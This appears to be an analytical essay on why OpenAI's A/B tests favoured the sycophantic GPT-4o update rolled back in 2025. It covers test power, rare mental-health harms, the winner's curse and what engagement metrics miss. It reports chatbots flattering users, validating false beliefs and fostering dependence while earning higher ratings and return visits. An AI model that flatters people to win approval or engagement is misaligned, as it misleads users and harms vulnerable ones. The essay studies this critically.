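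Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), she acknowledged that giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as a thumbs-up, was a mistake. She also described an internal debate over how much personality is too much, since some users liked the outgoing, emoji-rich GPT-4o and others cringed at it. This is consistent with OpenAI's account that testers worried about tone, but Jang was speaking publicly as an OpenAI manager.

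Her best-known remark, that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance", is hard to use as evidence because sources interpret it differently. Georgetown Law reads it as a comment on how the company incorporated user feedback. VentureBeat connects it to earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations, which had produced models that hedged excessively.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he said the update had made the model more likely to tell people things that "sound good in the moment", such as that they should break up with their boyfriend. He called this "really dangerous" and said OpenAI regards such behavior as a bug rather than something it designed. He referred listeners to the company's retrospective for the details, and his answer did not mention the testers' doubts or the reasons for launching anyway.

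### Return visits as a measure of success

Four employees told the Times that return visits helped HH to win, which would fit the way the company had come to judge ChatGPT. Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 after working on products at Dropbox and Instacart, told the Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. OpenAI had been a research laboratory that judged its work by how impressive it was, and some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

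Turley defended the measure on Lenny's Podcast, saying that retention, the share of users who keep coming back, "is actually the thing we look at". He added, "We don't care at all how much time you spend in the product." He argued that ChatGPT earns its money from subscriptions, so OpenAI gains when the product solves people's problems and they subscribe, and gains nothing from keeping them in a conversation. He attributed very roughly a third of the improvement in retention to better models, including the Model Behavior team's work on personality. So OpenAI saw ChatGPT's manner as one reason people come back, and a more ingratiating model could be expected to score well.

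In March 2026 the host of BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Turley to divide 100 points among possible measures of success. He put all of them on long-term retention, because people who are still coming back after three months must be getting their problems solved. (He also said that there is no single thing that OpenAI can optimize for, and that he watches the number of weekly users as well.)

The April test almost certainly could not measure three-month retention, because OpenAI had released GG only about four weeks before HH. The four employees spoke of people coming back daily, which a test can measure within days. OpenAI may have had a long-term goal, but its evidence for HH was about the short term.

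The measure remained important after the rollback. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition from other companies and wrote that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

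### The purchase of Statsig

On 2 September 2025, about four months after the rollback, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes software that companies use to run A/B tests. The software also provides feature flags, switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others. According to *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025), the price was $1.1 billion in stock and Statsig had 150 employees. Vijaye Raji, Statsig's founder, became chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications division, in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

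OpenAI had been a Statsig customer for some time. Statsig's *Test, launch and optimize your AI products* quotes Dave Cummings, an engineering manager for ChatGPT, who says that OpenAI wants to "iterate as fast as possible" and that the software helps it to learn efficiently. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that Statsig had "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". The Times does not name the measurement firm that Turley hired in 2023, but it was probably Statsig, because the Times mentions that OpenAI has since acquired the firm. OpenAI may well have run the April test on Statsig's software, though neither company has confirmed this.

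The purchase shows that OpenAI expected to keep running many live tests. Longer and more careful tests also need good software, so the purchase doesn't show that the company had failed to learn from HH. The software assigns users to test groups and compares the results, but people at OpenAI still have to choose which measures to compare and decide what to do when their own testers disagree with those measures.

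## What a small live test can and cannot detect

OpenAI has not disclosed how many people tried HH before the release, so outsiders cannot check whether its live test was large enough. They can still calculate what a test of a given size would detect. If each arm had 50,000 users, for example, the test would very likely detect a one-percentage-point rise in the share of users who come back the next day, but it would usually miss a 20% rise in the share who show signs of psychosis or mania.

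### How many users a test needs

Two groups of people behave a little differently even if they use the same model. If half of ChatGPT's users return on any given day, and OpenAI compares two groups of 100 users on the same version, 54 might return in one group and 47 in the other by chance. A gap of about seven percentage points is normal for groups this small. With a hundred times as many users, or 10,000 per group, the normal gap shrinks to a tenth of that, about 0.7 points.

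Statisticians call this normal size of a chance gap its standard error. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, at most 5% of the time, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. If the new model's real effect is exactly that size, the test will detect it only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. For the test to detect the effect 80% of the time, a common target known as 80% power, the real effect must be 2.8 standard errors.

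For a yes/no outcome, such as whether a user returned, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of users in each arm and p is the mean of the two arms' rates. If d is the real difference between the rates, setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) states this rule for any kind of measure, and *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the version for yes/no outcomes. If the new model raises the daily return rate from 50% to 51%, the average rate p is 0.505 and the difference d is 0.01, so each arm needs about 40,000 users. Detecting a rise half as large would take four times as many users, because the formula squares d.

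Most changes to websites have smaller effects than that. Kohavi and colleagues cite thousands of experiments at Microsoft and its search engine Bing, where effects rarely exceeded 0.3%. A relative rise of 0.3% would take daily return from 50% to 50.15%, and a test would need about 1.8 million users per arm to detect it reliably. But a new model changes every answer a user reads, so its effect may well be larger than that of a typical website change.

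The formula also assumes that every observation comes from a different person. That is true of daily return, but one user can give dozens of thumbs-ups. A hundred from one person are much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's users than one each from a hundred people. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that should have taken one week by the standard formula but needed four once they allowed for repeated observations of the same users. So even if OpenAI published the number of ratings that HH received, we would still need to know how many people gave them.

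### Rare harms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI made the estimate after it released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. The figure is a prevalence that includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it does not measure how many people any model harmed. Nobody has published the rate among HH's users, but 0.07% is a realistic starting point for calculating how well a live test can detect a change in something rare and serious.

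| Change caused by the new model | Users needed per arm | Chance of detection with 50,000 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return rises from 50% to 51% | 40,000 | 89% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania rise by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084% | 630,000 | 12% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania double, from 0.07% to 0.14% | 34,000 | 93% |

In the middle row, a test with 50,000 users per arm would produce about 35 cases with the current model and 42 with the new one, on average. Chance alone typically moves the gap by about nine cases, so a gap of seven would not stand out. The gap would have to be about 17 cases to reach statistical significance. Yet if the new model were released to 500 million weekly users, the same increase in the rate would mean 70,000 more people showing these signs each week.

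When an outcome is rare, a test's precision depends mainly on how many cases it finds. An arm of 630,000 users is large enough because it would contain about 440 cases even under the current model. If the outcome were ten times rarer, each arm would need about ten times as many users.

OpenAI had enough users for a test of this size. Two arms of 630,000 users each would together include only about a quarter of one percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. A larger test gives a possibly harmful model to more people, which is a reason to enlarge it in steps. In this example, though, the test would produce about 88 additional cases a week, compared with 70,000 after a full release.

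A test with 50,000 users per arm would detect a doubling of the rate, but only if someone counted the cases. OpenAI was not yet counting them in April 2025, so it could have missed a doubling in a test of any size.

Counting these cases is also harder than counting return visits. OpenAI points out that when a condition is rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the 0.07% are all real cases, and an automated detector finds 80% of them but also flags one in a thousand other users. Nearly two thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Because these would add noise to both arms, a test would need about 94,000 users per arm to detect a doubling of real cases, instead of 34,000.

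The worst outcomes are rarer still. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters cannot have found every case, but even a hundred times as many would be about one per 100,000 weekly users, spread over months. A test arm of 50,000 users would probably contain none.

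A live test that finds no cases can still miss a problem that affects many people. If the true rate is r, the chance that none of n users is affected is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after zero cases among n users, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three." For 50,000 users, that limit is 0.006%, or 30,000 people out of 500 million.

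The rule applies to expert testing too. If OpenAI's testers had held 1,000 conversations with HH and seen nothing dangerous, up to three conversations in a thousand could still have been dangerous. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones people actually have. An experienced model designer at work is unlikely to talk to the model the way someone would who has stopped sleeping and believes that the radio is addressing him.

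### Averages that hide a minority

Even a large test can miss harm to a few people if its results are averages. Suppose daily return rises from 50% to 51%. Everyone may have become slightly more likely to come back, or 2% of users may have gone from visiting on half of all days to visiting every day, while nothing changed for anyone else. Both changes produce the same average, so a launch decision based on the average would not distinguish between them.

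The difference matters because heavy use harmed some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users who, in the spring and summer of 2025, returned to ChatGPT every day for many hours, "with devastating consequences". Such users would have counted in the new model's favor in a test that treats return visits as a good result.

A harm can also go unnoticed in an average even when it lowers some users' ratings. Suppose 99% of users rate a new model 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale and 1% rate it five points lower. The average still rises by about 0.05 points. To notice the unhappy 1%, someone has to look at the spread of the ratings as well as the mean.

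OpenAI could break its results down by type of user, but each subgroup would then be a smaller test. A group that makes up 1% of users would have only 500 people in each arm, enough to reliably detect only a change of about nine percentage points or more in the daily return rate. If OpenAI checked twenty subgroups, it should also expect about one statistically significant difference by chance. It would also have to know who belongs to each group, which is difficult for people prone to delusions because few of them tell a chatbot so in advance.

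It may be easier to count extreme behavior directly, such as the share of users who spend more than four hours a day with ChatGPT. Each user either passes that threshold or doesn't, so the usual formula for yes/no outcomes applies. If 1% of users were that heavy under the current model, a test with about 43,000 users per arm would detect a rise to 1.2%. OpenAI would still have to find out whether those people were in trouble or had a harmless reason for heavy use, such as a long writing project.

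### Tests that end too soon

People's reactions to a new version change as they get used to it. Some changes please people initially because they are new, which analysts call a novelty effect. For example, a user may enjoy ChatGPT's compliments at first but get sick of them after dozens more. Other changes annoy people until they adapt. A short test can therefore make a change look better or worse than it will once people are used to it. Adding users does not correct this, because the added users are also reacting to something new.

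Showing more ads on a Google results page brings in more clicks at once, but users may gradually learn to ignore the ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning. Running an A/B test for longer did not work, because the immediate effect of the ads shifted with the seasons and with other updates, and these shifts could hide the slow change in users.

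The researchers instead showed one group the new ads and another the old ones, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had learned. To measure learning as it happened, they also picked a new third group each day from people who normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. This group saw the same ads that day as the first group but had not had months to get used to them, so a difference in clicks between the two again measured learning.

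Users clicked less after a period of poor ads and more after a period of good ones. Their behavior changed quickly at first and then more slowly, approaching its new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, although a short test might have shown better results with more ads.

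A similar curve could turn a good short-term result for a chatbot into a bad one. Suppose a flattering model raises daily return by one point on the first day, but users slowly lose trust in it, so the effect exponentially approaches a loss of two points with a time constant of 30 days. The effect would turn negative after about 12 days, but a one-week test would record an average gain of about 0.7 points. With ten million users, the test would measure that gain very precisely, and OpenAI would release a model that eventually drives people away.

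These numbers are invented, and ignoring ads is a very different habit from confiding in a chatbot. The Google study is good evidence that short and long tests of the same change can disagree, but it provides no evidence that they would have disagreed about HH.

What happened after the release does not fit a simple novelty effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away. If people tire of flattery within a day or two, even a one-week test should have detected that. Perhaps the complainers were a minority whose opinion barely moved the averages. Or people may have minded the flattery more once they saw that everyone got it. When ChatGPT calls someone in a small test a genius, he has no way of knowing that it has told other users the same, but after a full release he can see their screenshots. An A/B test cannot measure this kind of effect, because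 it compares individuals while most of the people around them still have the old version.

Harms that develop slowly are a better argument for longer tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some users were caught up in ChatGPT's validation for a few hours and others for weeks or months. In August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A week-long test cannot show how a month of using the new model affects someone, and a measure based on single answers does not capture what happens across a hundred of them.

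Developers cannot wait three months before every update, so they look for a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result, which statisticians call a surrogate. A surrogate is safe to use if a change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. Next-day return would be a good surrogate for three-month retention if whatever brought users back the next day also kept them for three months. Flattery may break this link by increasing next-day visits while reducing trust over time.

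Google built a model of this kind. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) used short-term measures to predict how users' clicking would change, and found that the change depended on the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to. But each data point required its own long-term study, so the researchers had few. They also found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than those of changes in ad quality. OpenAI would have been in a worse position in April 2025, because its few major updates to GPT-4o could not have taught it much about how users respond over many months to a model that flatters them more than any earlier one did.

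Another remedy is a holdout group, a small share of users who do not get the new versions. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook and similar platforms use such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. A holdout could have caught a gradual drift in ChatGPT, where each update flatters slightly more than the last but the change looks small because OpenAI compares each update only with its predecessor. Such drift is plausible, since Altman wrote on X soon after HH's release that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The drawback is that some users would go without real improvements, such as GG's gains in math and coding.

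### Why the best of several candidates looks better than it is

OpenAI put a handful of candidates into the live test, and HH stood out. Part of a winner's lead is usually luck. If five candidates are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, and the highest score is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value. With 50,000 users per arm and a true daily return rate of 50%, one arm's standard error is 0.22 points, so the winner would appear to bring back 50.26% of its users. With 1,000 users per arm, it would appear to bring back almost 52%.

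Testing several candidates also makes a false success more likely. If a new model is exactly as good as the current one, it has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If OpenAI compares five such models with the current one, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is about 9%.

Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the choice of a winner from the estimate of how good it is. If a company has to deploy one of the candidates, the one with the highest score is generally still the best choice, and if they are all equal, it doesn't matter which one wins. The inflated score becomes a problem when the company uses it to decide whether the winner is worth deploying at all. OpenAI faced this decision when it weighed HH's results against its testers' doubts.

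One correction, called cross-fitting, is to choose the winner with half of the users and measure its performance with the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed bias best when the candidates were similar. When one candidate was far better than the rest, the uncorrected score was more accurate. Corrections also tend to make an estimate noisier, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether the winner beats its current version.

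Repeating the test would be simpler. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) dismisses large-scale replication as prohibitively expensive for companies that run many experiments. But OpenAI had only one decision to make, about the default model for 500 million people, and it could have compared HH alone with the current version on new users. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

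A single candidate can benefit from the same kind of luck if the test is too small. A 2023 journal article reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons had raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues ran three new tests, each with more than two thousand times as many users, and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. A small test can reach significance only when the observed effect is large, so when the true effect is small, any significant result exaggerates it. For example, the rise in signs of psychosis from 35 to 42 cases is an increase of 20%, but in the one test out of eight that detected it, it would look like an increase of about 50% or more.

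### What a larger test would have changed

HH may have won by luck. OpenAI has not published HH's margin, and if the candidates were all about equal, HH's lead would have almost disappeared in a larger test. A smaller lead might have changed the decision to release HH, because OpenAI relied on users' positive reactions when it overruled its testers.

But luck is the less likely explanation. OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we should expect users to have liked it. The employees who spoke to the Times also remembered HH doing well on two measures, users' preferences and daily return. (These are not fully independent, since the same people supplied both and may return more often because they like the answers.)

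If users really preferred HH, a larger test would have been more likely to show it. If HH raised daily return from 50% to 51%, a test with 5,000 users per arm would have had only a 17% chance of detecting the increase. With 50,000 users per arm, the chance would have been 89%. With 500,000, it would have been nearly 100%, and the margin of error on the difference would have been 0.2 percentage points either way. A test that was far too small would therefore have had the best chance of preventing HH's release, because its results would probably have been inconclusive and OpenAI might then have listened to its experts.

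A larger test would also have included more of the people who post screenshots and write angry messages, so OpenAI might have read their complaints before the full release. But those complaints would have arrived alongside the test's metrics, which would still have favored HH.

In its account of the failure, OpenAI writes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show in enough detail how the model performed on sycophancy. It does not blame the size of the test. A test with too few users can miss a rare harm, but a small sample does not explain why a test favors a flattering model that most of its users like. With the same metrics and ten times as many users, the experts who thought HH felt slightly off would have had an even harder time persuading OpenAI to hold it back.

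## What thumbs, side-by-side choices and return visits measure

OpenAI's A/B tests compare models by thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use such as return visits. All three record what users do, which OpenAI takes as a sign that a model is useful. Flattery can also raise all three, though in different ways.

### Thumbs ratings

Users who click the thumbs-up under an answer record that they liked it, usually soon after reading it. By then they know whether the answer was clear and addressed their question, and if they asked for code, they may have run it. But a user who asked whether to open a soggy cereal cafe won't know how good the advice was until the cafe has been open for a while. A thumbs-up is therefore decent evidence about answers that users can check right away, but much weaker evidence about advice, where a model also has the most opportunity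 to flatter.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) tested how people rate flattering advice. In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four personal disputes from Reddit and imagined themselves as the poster. Reddit's users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months older than HH, had sided with the posters. Each participant then read, at random, either GPT-4o's answer or one that agreed with Reddit's users.

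In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to justify the user's actions or to condemn them. The table compares the flattering answers with the critical ones.

| What participants reported | Dispute from Reddit | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
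| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. They don't seem to have recognized the flattery, since they called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

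One weakness of the second experiment is that the critical chatbot was instructed to call the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done. Some users were presumably in the right and had good reason to rate it poorly. A balanced chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one, or better. The first experiment avoids this problem because outsiders had found the posters at fault, but its participants were rating advice about somebody else's quarrel. Cheng and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people rate agreement above condemnation, but weaker evidence that they rate flattery above tactful candor, which is the comparison that matters for a default model.

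Ratings from real conversations suggest that people object to bad advice once they notice the damage. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their judgment. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, using a Claude model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-ups was again above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a personal message that Claude had written for them. Some of these users told Claude that they had regretted the message instantly, or that "it wasn't me".

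Ratings in the second group are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify it. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Still, the difference makes sense, because users who regret a message know that something went wrong, while users who have come to believe in a conspiracy think Claude has helped them see the truth.

### Side-by-side choices

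OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It takes the choice as evidence that one model answers better than the other. Unlike with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, users can see the answer they are rejecting, and if the two answers give opposite verdicts on a user's plan, that is a hint that at least one is wrong. Side-by-side choices also remove the effect of some people rating more generously than others, since each person judges both answers by their own standard.

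Side-by-side choices are probably the best of the three measures of which answer people like, but they measure only that. Chatbot Arena collects such choices. Seeing both answers evidently did not protect its users from flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they strongly favored answers that agreed with them when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

A measure that also takes honesty into account may do somewhat better. Sharma and colleagues generated 360 conversations designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgment, for instance by deciding a moral question for them. They had Claude write 32 replies to each and picked the best using an Anthropic preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the winning reply took over the user's judgment. So the preference model did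 not favor such replies, as users' thumbs had, but it did not select against them either. This is only rough evidence, because the conversations were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent.

Side-by-side choices also do not measure how much was at stake. Suppose a user asks ten questions. Nine are about recipes and emails, and for each of these the two models' answers are equally good, so he picks the one with the friendly compliment. In the tenth he asks whether he can stop taking his medication, and he picks the candid answer, so the flattering model wins nine to one.

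If a company averages its results over all conversations, a model's answers about code can easily outweigh its answers about marriage. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that about 40% concerned software development. Fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

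### Queries, conversations and return visits

Usage data is valuable because it covers all users, including the large majority who never rate an answer. Its disadvantage is that people use a product more for very different reasons, some of them bad.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a live test on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted had to search again, and the ads became more attractive next to such poor results. Bing would have released the bug to all users if it had judged the test by these two figures.

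The number of queries a person makes is the number of visits times the number of queries per visit. Bad results can raise queries per visit, but over time they should lower the number of visits, because people give up on a search engine that fails them. A search engine should therefore count visits. Bing's main metric was sessions per user, according to HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*.

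By this standard, OpenAI's attention to return visits was good practice. But Bing gave people links and could not flatter them. People return to a search engine mostly because it finds things. They may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it is nice to them, and a count of visits does not distinguish between the two.

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at the company tried to raise retention by having a chatbot write four possible replies to each message and send the one that a reward model scored highest. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. They gave each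 version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model. Chai's retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 users.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

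The version that kept people talking longest improved retention the least. The version that avoided unsatisfactory replies brought back many more people but barely lengthened their conversations. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference in retention is unlikely to be due to chance. This makes Nick Turley's claim that OpenAI doesn't care how long people spend in ChatGPT easier to defend, because time spent and retention can measure quite different things.

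Irvine and colleagues also found that usage depends on the speed of replies as well as their content. Delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and delaying it by two seconds made them 6% shorter. If HH replied faster or slower than the version in the comparison arm, the difference in speed may explain part of any difference in use.

Their paper is an unfinished draft with several numbers missing, and it treats engagement as the goal. Nobody at Chai measured whether the users who stayed were better off. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on social chatbots, acknowledges that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest". It offers average time per visiting user as an alternative, but that resembles conversation length, which had diverged from retention in Chai's test.

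### Choices that people regret

Even return visits can mislead when people do things in the moment that they do not want on reflection. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built an economic model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The platform in their model wants to make its users happy, but it can observe only their engagement. Some changes to its content make users happier as well as more engaged, but others increase engagement while making users less happy, and can leave them in long sessions that they get very little out of. Since engagement rises in both cases, the platform cannot use it to tell which kind of change it has made.

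The model also allows for a sudden collapse in use, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. A man opens ChatGPT every evening with one question, and the answer is worth ten points to him. He then stays to enjoy the compliments and loses one point of sleep for every minute he stays. At first he stays for four minutes and gains six points overall. After an update that flatters him more, he stays for eight minutes and gains only two. After another, he stays for twelve minutes, loses two points each evening, and eventually decides to stop opening ChatGPT. Until then, every update looked like a success because he kept returning and stayed longer. Kleinberg and his colleagues call this quitting "cold turkey".

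They wrote about media platforms, and their theoretical model can show only that such a pattern is possible. It also covers just one of the ways flattery might mislead OpenAI. The man in the example knows that he should go to bed, but the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not appear to be acting against their better judgment, because they mistakenly thought the advice was good.

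### How the heaviest users fare

If return visits were simply a sign of usefulness, we might expect the heaviest ChatGPT users to be doing at least as well as other people. Research by OpenAI and MIT that preceded HH is relevant to whether they are.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of ChatGPT voice mode users that received 4,076 responses. The survey compared people who had ranked among the day's 1,000 heaviest voice users with a random sample and found only small differences. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

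The month-long trial produced stronger results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. After adjusting for how each person started, the researchers found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by time spent, the groups that used ChatGPT most had the clearest declines in socializing and the clearest increases in dependence and compulsive use.

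These results do not establish that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned the version of ChatGPT but not the amount of use. Participants who had less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, so part of the connection may exist because isolation led to more use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socializing was also modest, at −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

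The trial was also limited because only 981 of its 2,539 recruits completed it and no group went without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the trial is a poor guide to people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

Its randomized comparison of the three versions had more mixed results. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But for a given amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This suggests that a manner that attracts more use does not necessarily hurt people. However, comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the engaging voice did by increasing their use, and the voice's advantages faded among heavier users. If more users return each day, their lives could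 be getting better or worse, and OpenAI would need other evidence to find out which.

### Choosing a winner on a mixed measure

When a measure combines usefulness and flattery, a company that tests several candidate models and picks the one with the highest score will tend to get more of both. Suppose a model's score is the sum of a usefulness part and a flattery part, and that the two parts are independent and vary equally across candidates. On average, half of the winner's lead will then be flattery, because a high total is as likely to come from one part as the other.

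More generally, if both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), flattery's share of the winner's expected lead is

σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_U²)

where σ_F and σ_U are the standard deviations of flattery and usefulness, or how much each typically differs between candidates.

With five candidates and a standard deviation of one point each for usefulness and flattery, the total scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads an average candidate by about 1.64 points, with 0.82 each from usefulness and flattery. By picking the highest total, the company unintentionally gets 71% of the 1.16 points of flattery it would have gained by deliberately picking the most flattering candidate.

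The winner's value depends on how much harm flattery does. If flattery is harmless, users get a model that is 0.82 points more useful. If each point of flattery removes a point of real value, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the company would have done as well by picking a candidate at random.

Good offline tests can make this worse. OpenAI kept only the candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and these may have been more alike in usefulness than the ones it dropped. If usefulness varies half as much as flattery among the finalists, flattery makes up 80% of the winner's expected lead. The winner is then expected to score 1.04 points higher on flattery but only 0.26 points higher on usefulness than a finalist chosen at random, which makes it the worse model if flattery does as much harm as before.

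Real candidates may violate these assumptions. For example, more useful models may also be more candid. Usefulness and flattery would then partly offset each other and the winner's lead would shrink, but if the two vary equally, half of the remaining lead would still come from flattery. The more important unknown is how much the finalists for the April update differed on each, and OpenAI has not published anything that would allow an estimate.

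### The case for OpenAI's measures

The same formula can also support OpenAI's defense. If usefulness varies three times as much as flattery, flattery accounts for only 10% of the winner's expected lead, and the measure works well. This may be the usual case. A model that writes broken code or misunderstands questions will lose users however charming it is, since they can easily switch to a competitor. Hannah Wong's argument that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful is plausible for most people and most updates. It is less convincing when OpenAI is choosing among candidate models it has already screened for ability.

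Bad ratings also expose real faults. Chai's users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies would get at least three stars, conversations became about 10% longer. When they trained it to predict four-star replies, the gain was only about 1%, well within the margin of error. Low ratings thus seem to have been more informative than the difference between three and four stars. Conversation length is a doubtful measure, as the retention test showed, but the result fits OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company can investigate such complaints without training its models to get the highest ratings.

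Users' affection for GPT-4o outlasted its novelty. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Some of them had used it for more than a year. A warm manner may be much of what makes a chatbot useful to a lonely or discouraged person, and encouragement can be truthful. But the protests are hard to interpret, because people would also protest at losing something they had come to depend on.

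### Whether long-term satisfaction would work better

OpenAI planned to emphasize "long-term user satisfaction" after the rollback, but it did not define the phrase or specify a period. The phrase could mean asking people months later how satisfied they are, or measuring retention after three months, the metric Turley prefers.

Waiting a few months to collect ratings would help with some kinds of flattery. By then, a user may have tired of the compliments, regretted the message the chatbot wrote for him or seen the cafe fail. A late rating would reflect this experience, unlike a thumbs-up on the day of the advice. The man who loses sleep over ChatGPT would also be gone from the retention figures by then, if he ever quits.

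Measuring retention over a longer period would not help much in detecting dependence. The scale Fang and colleagues used for emotional dependence measures distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Someone with a high score is very likely to be back in three months and may sincerely report being satisfied, so a developer measuring retention would count that person as a success. Developers can also train a model for longer-term retention, as Chai did when it raised 30-day retention by 30% without checking whether anyone benefited.

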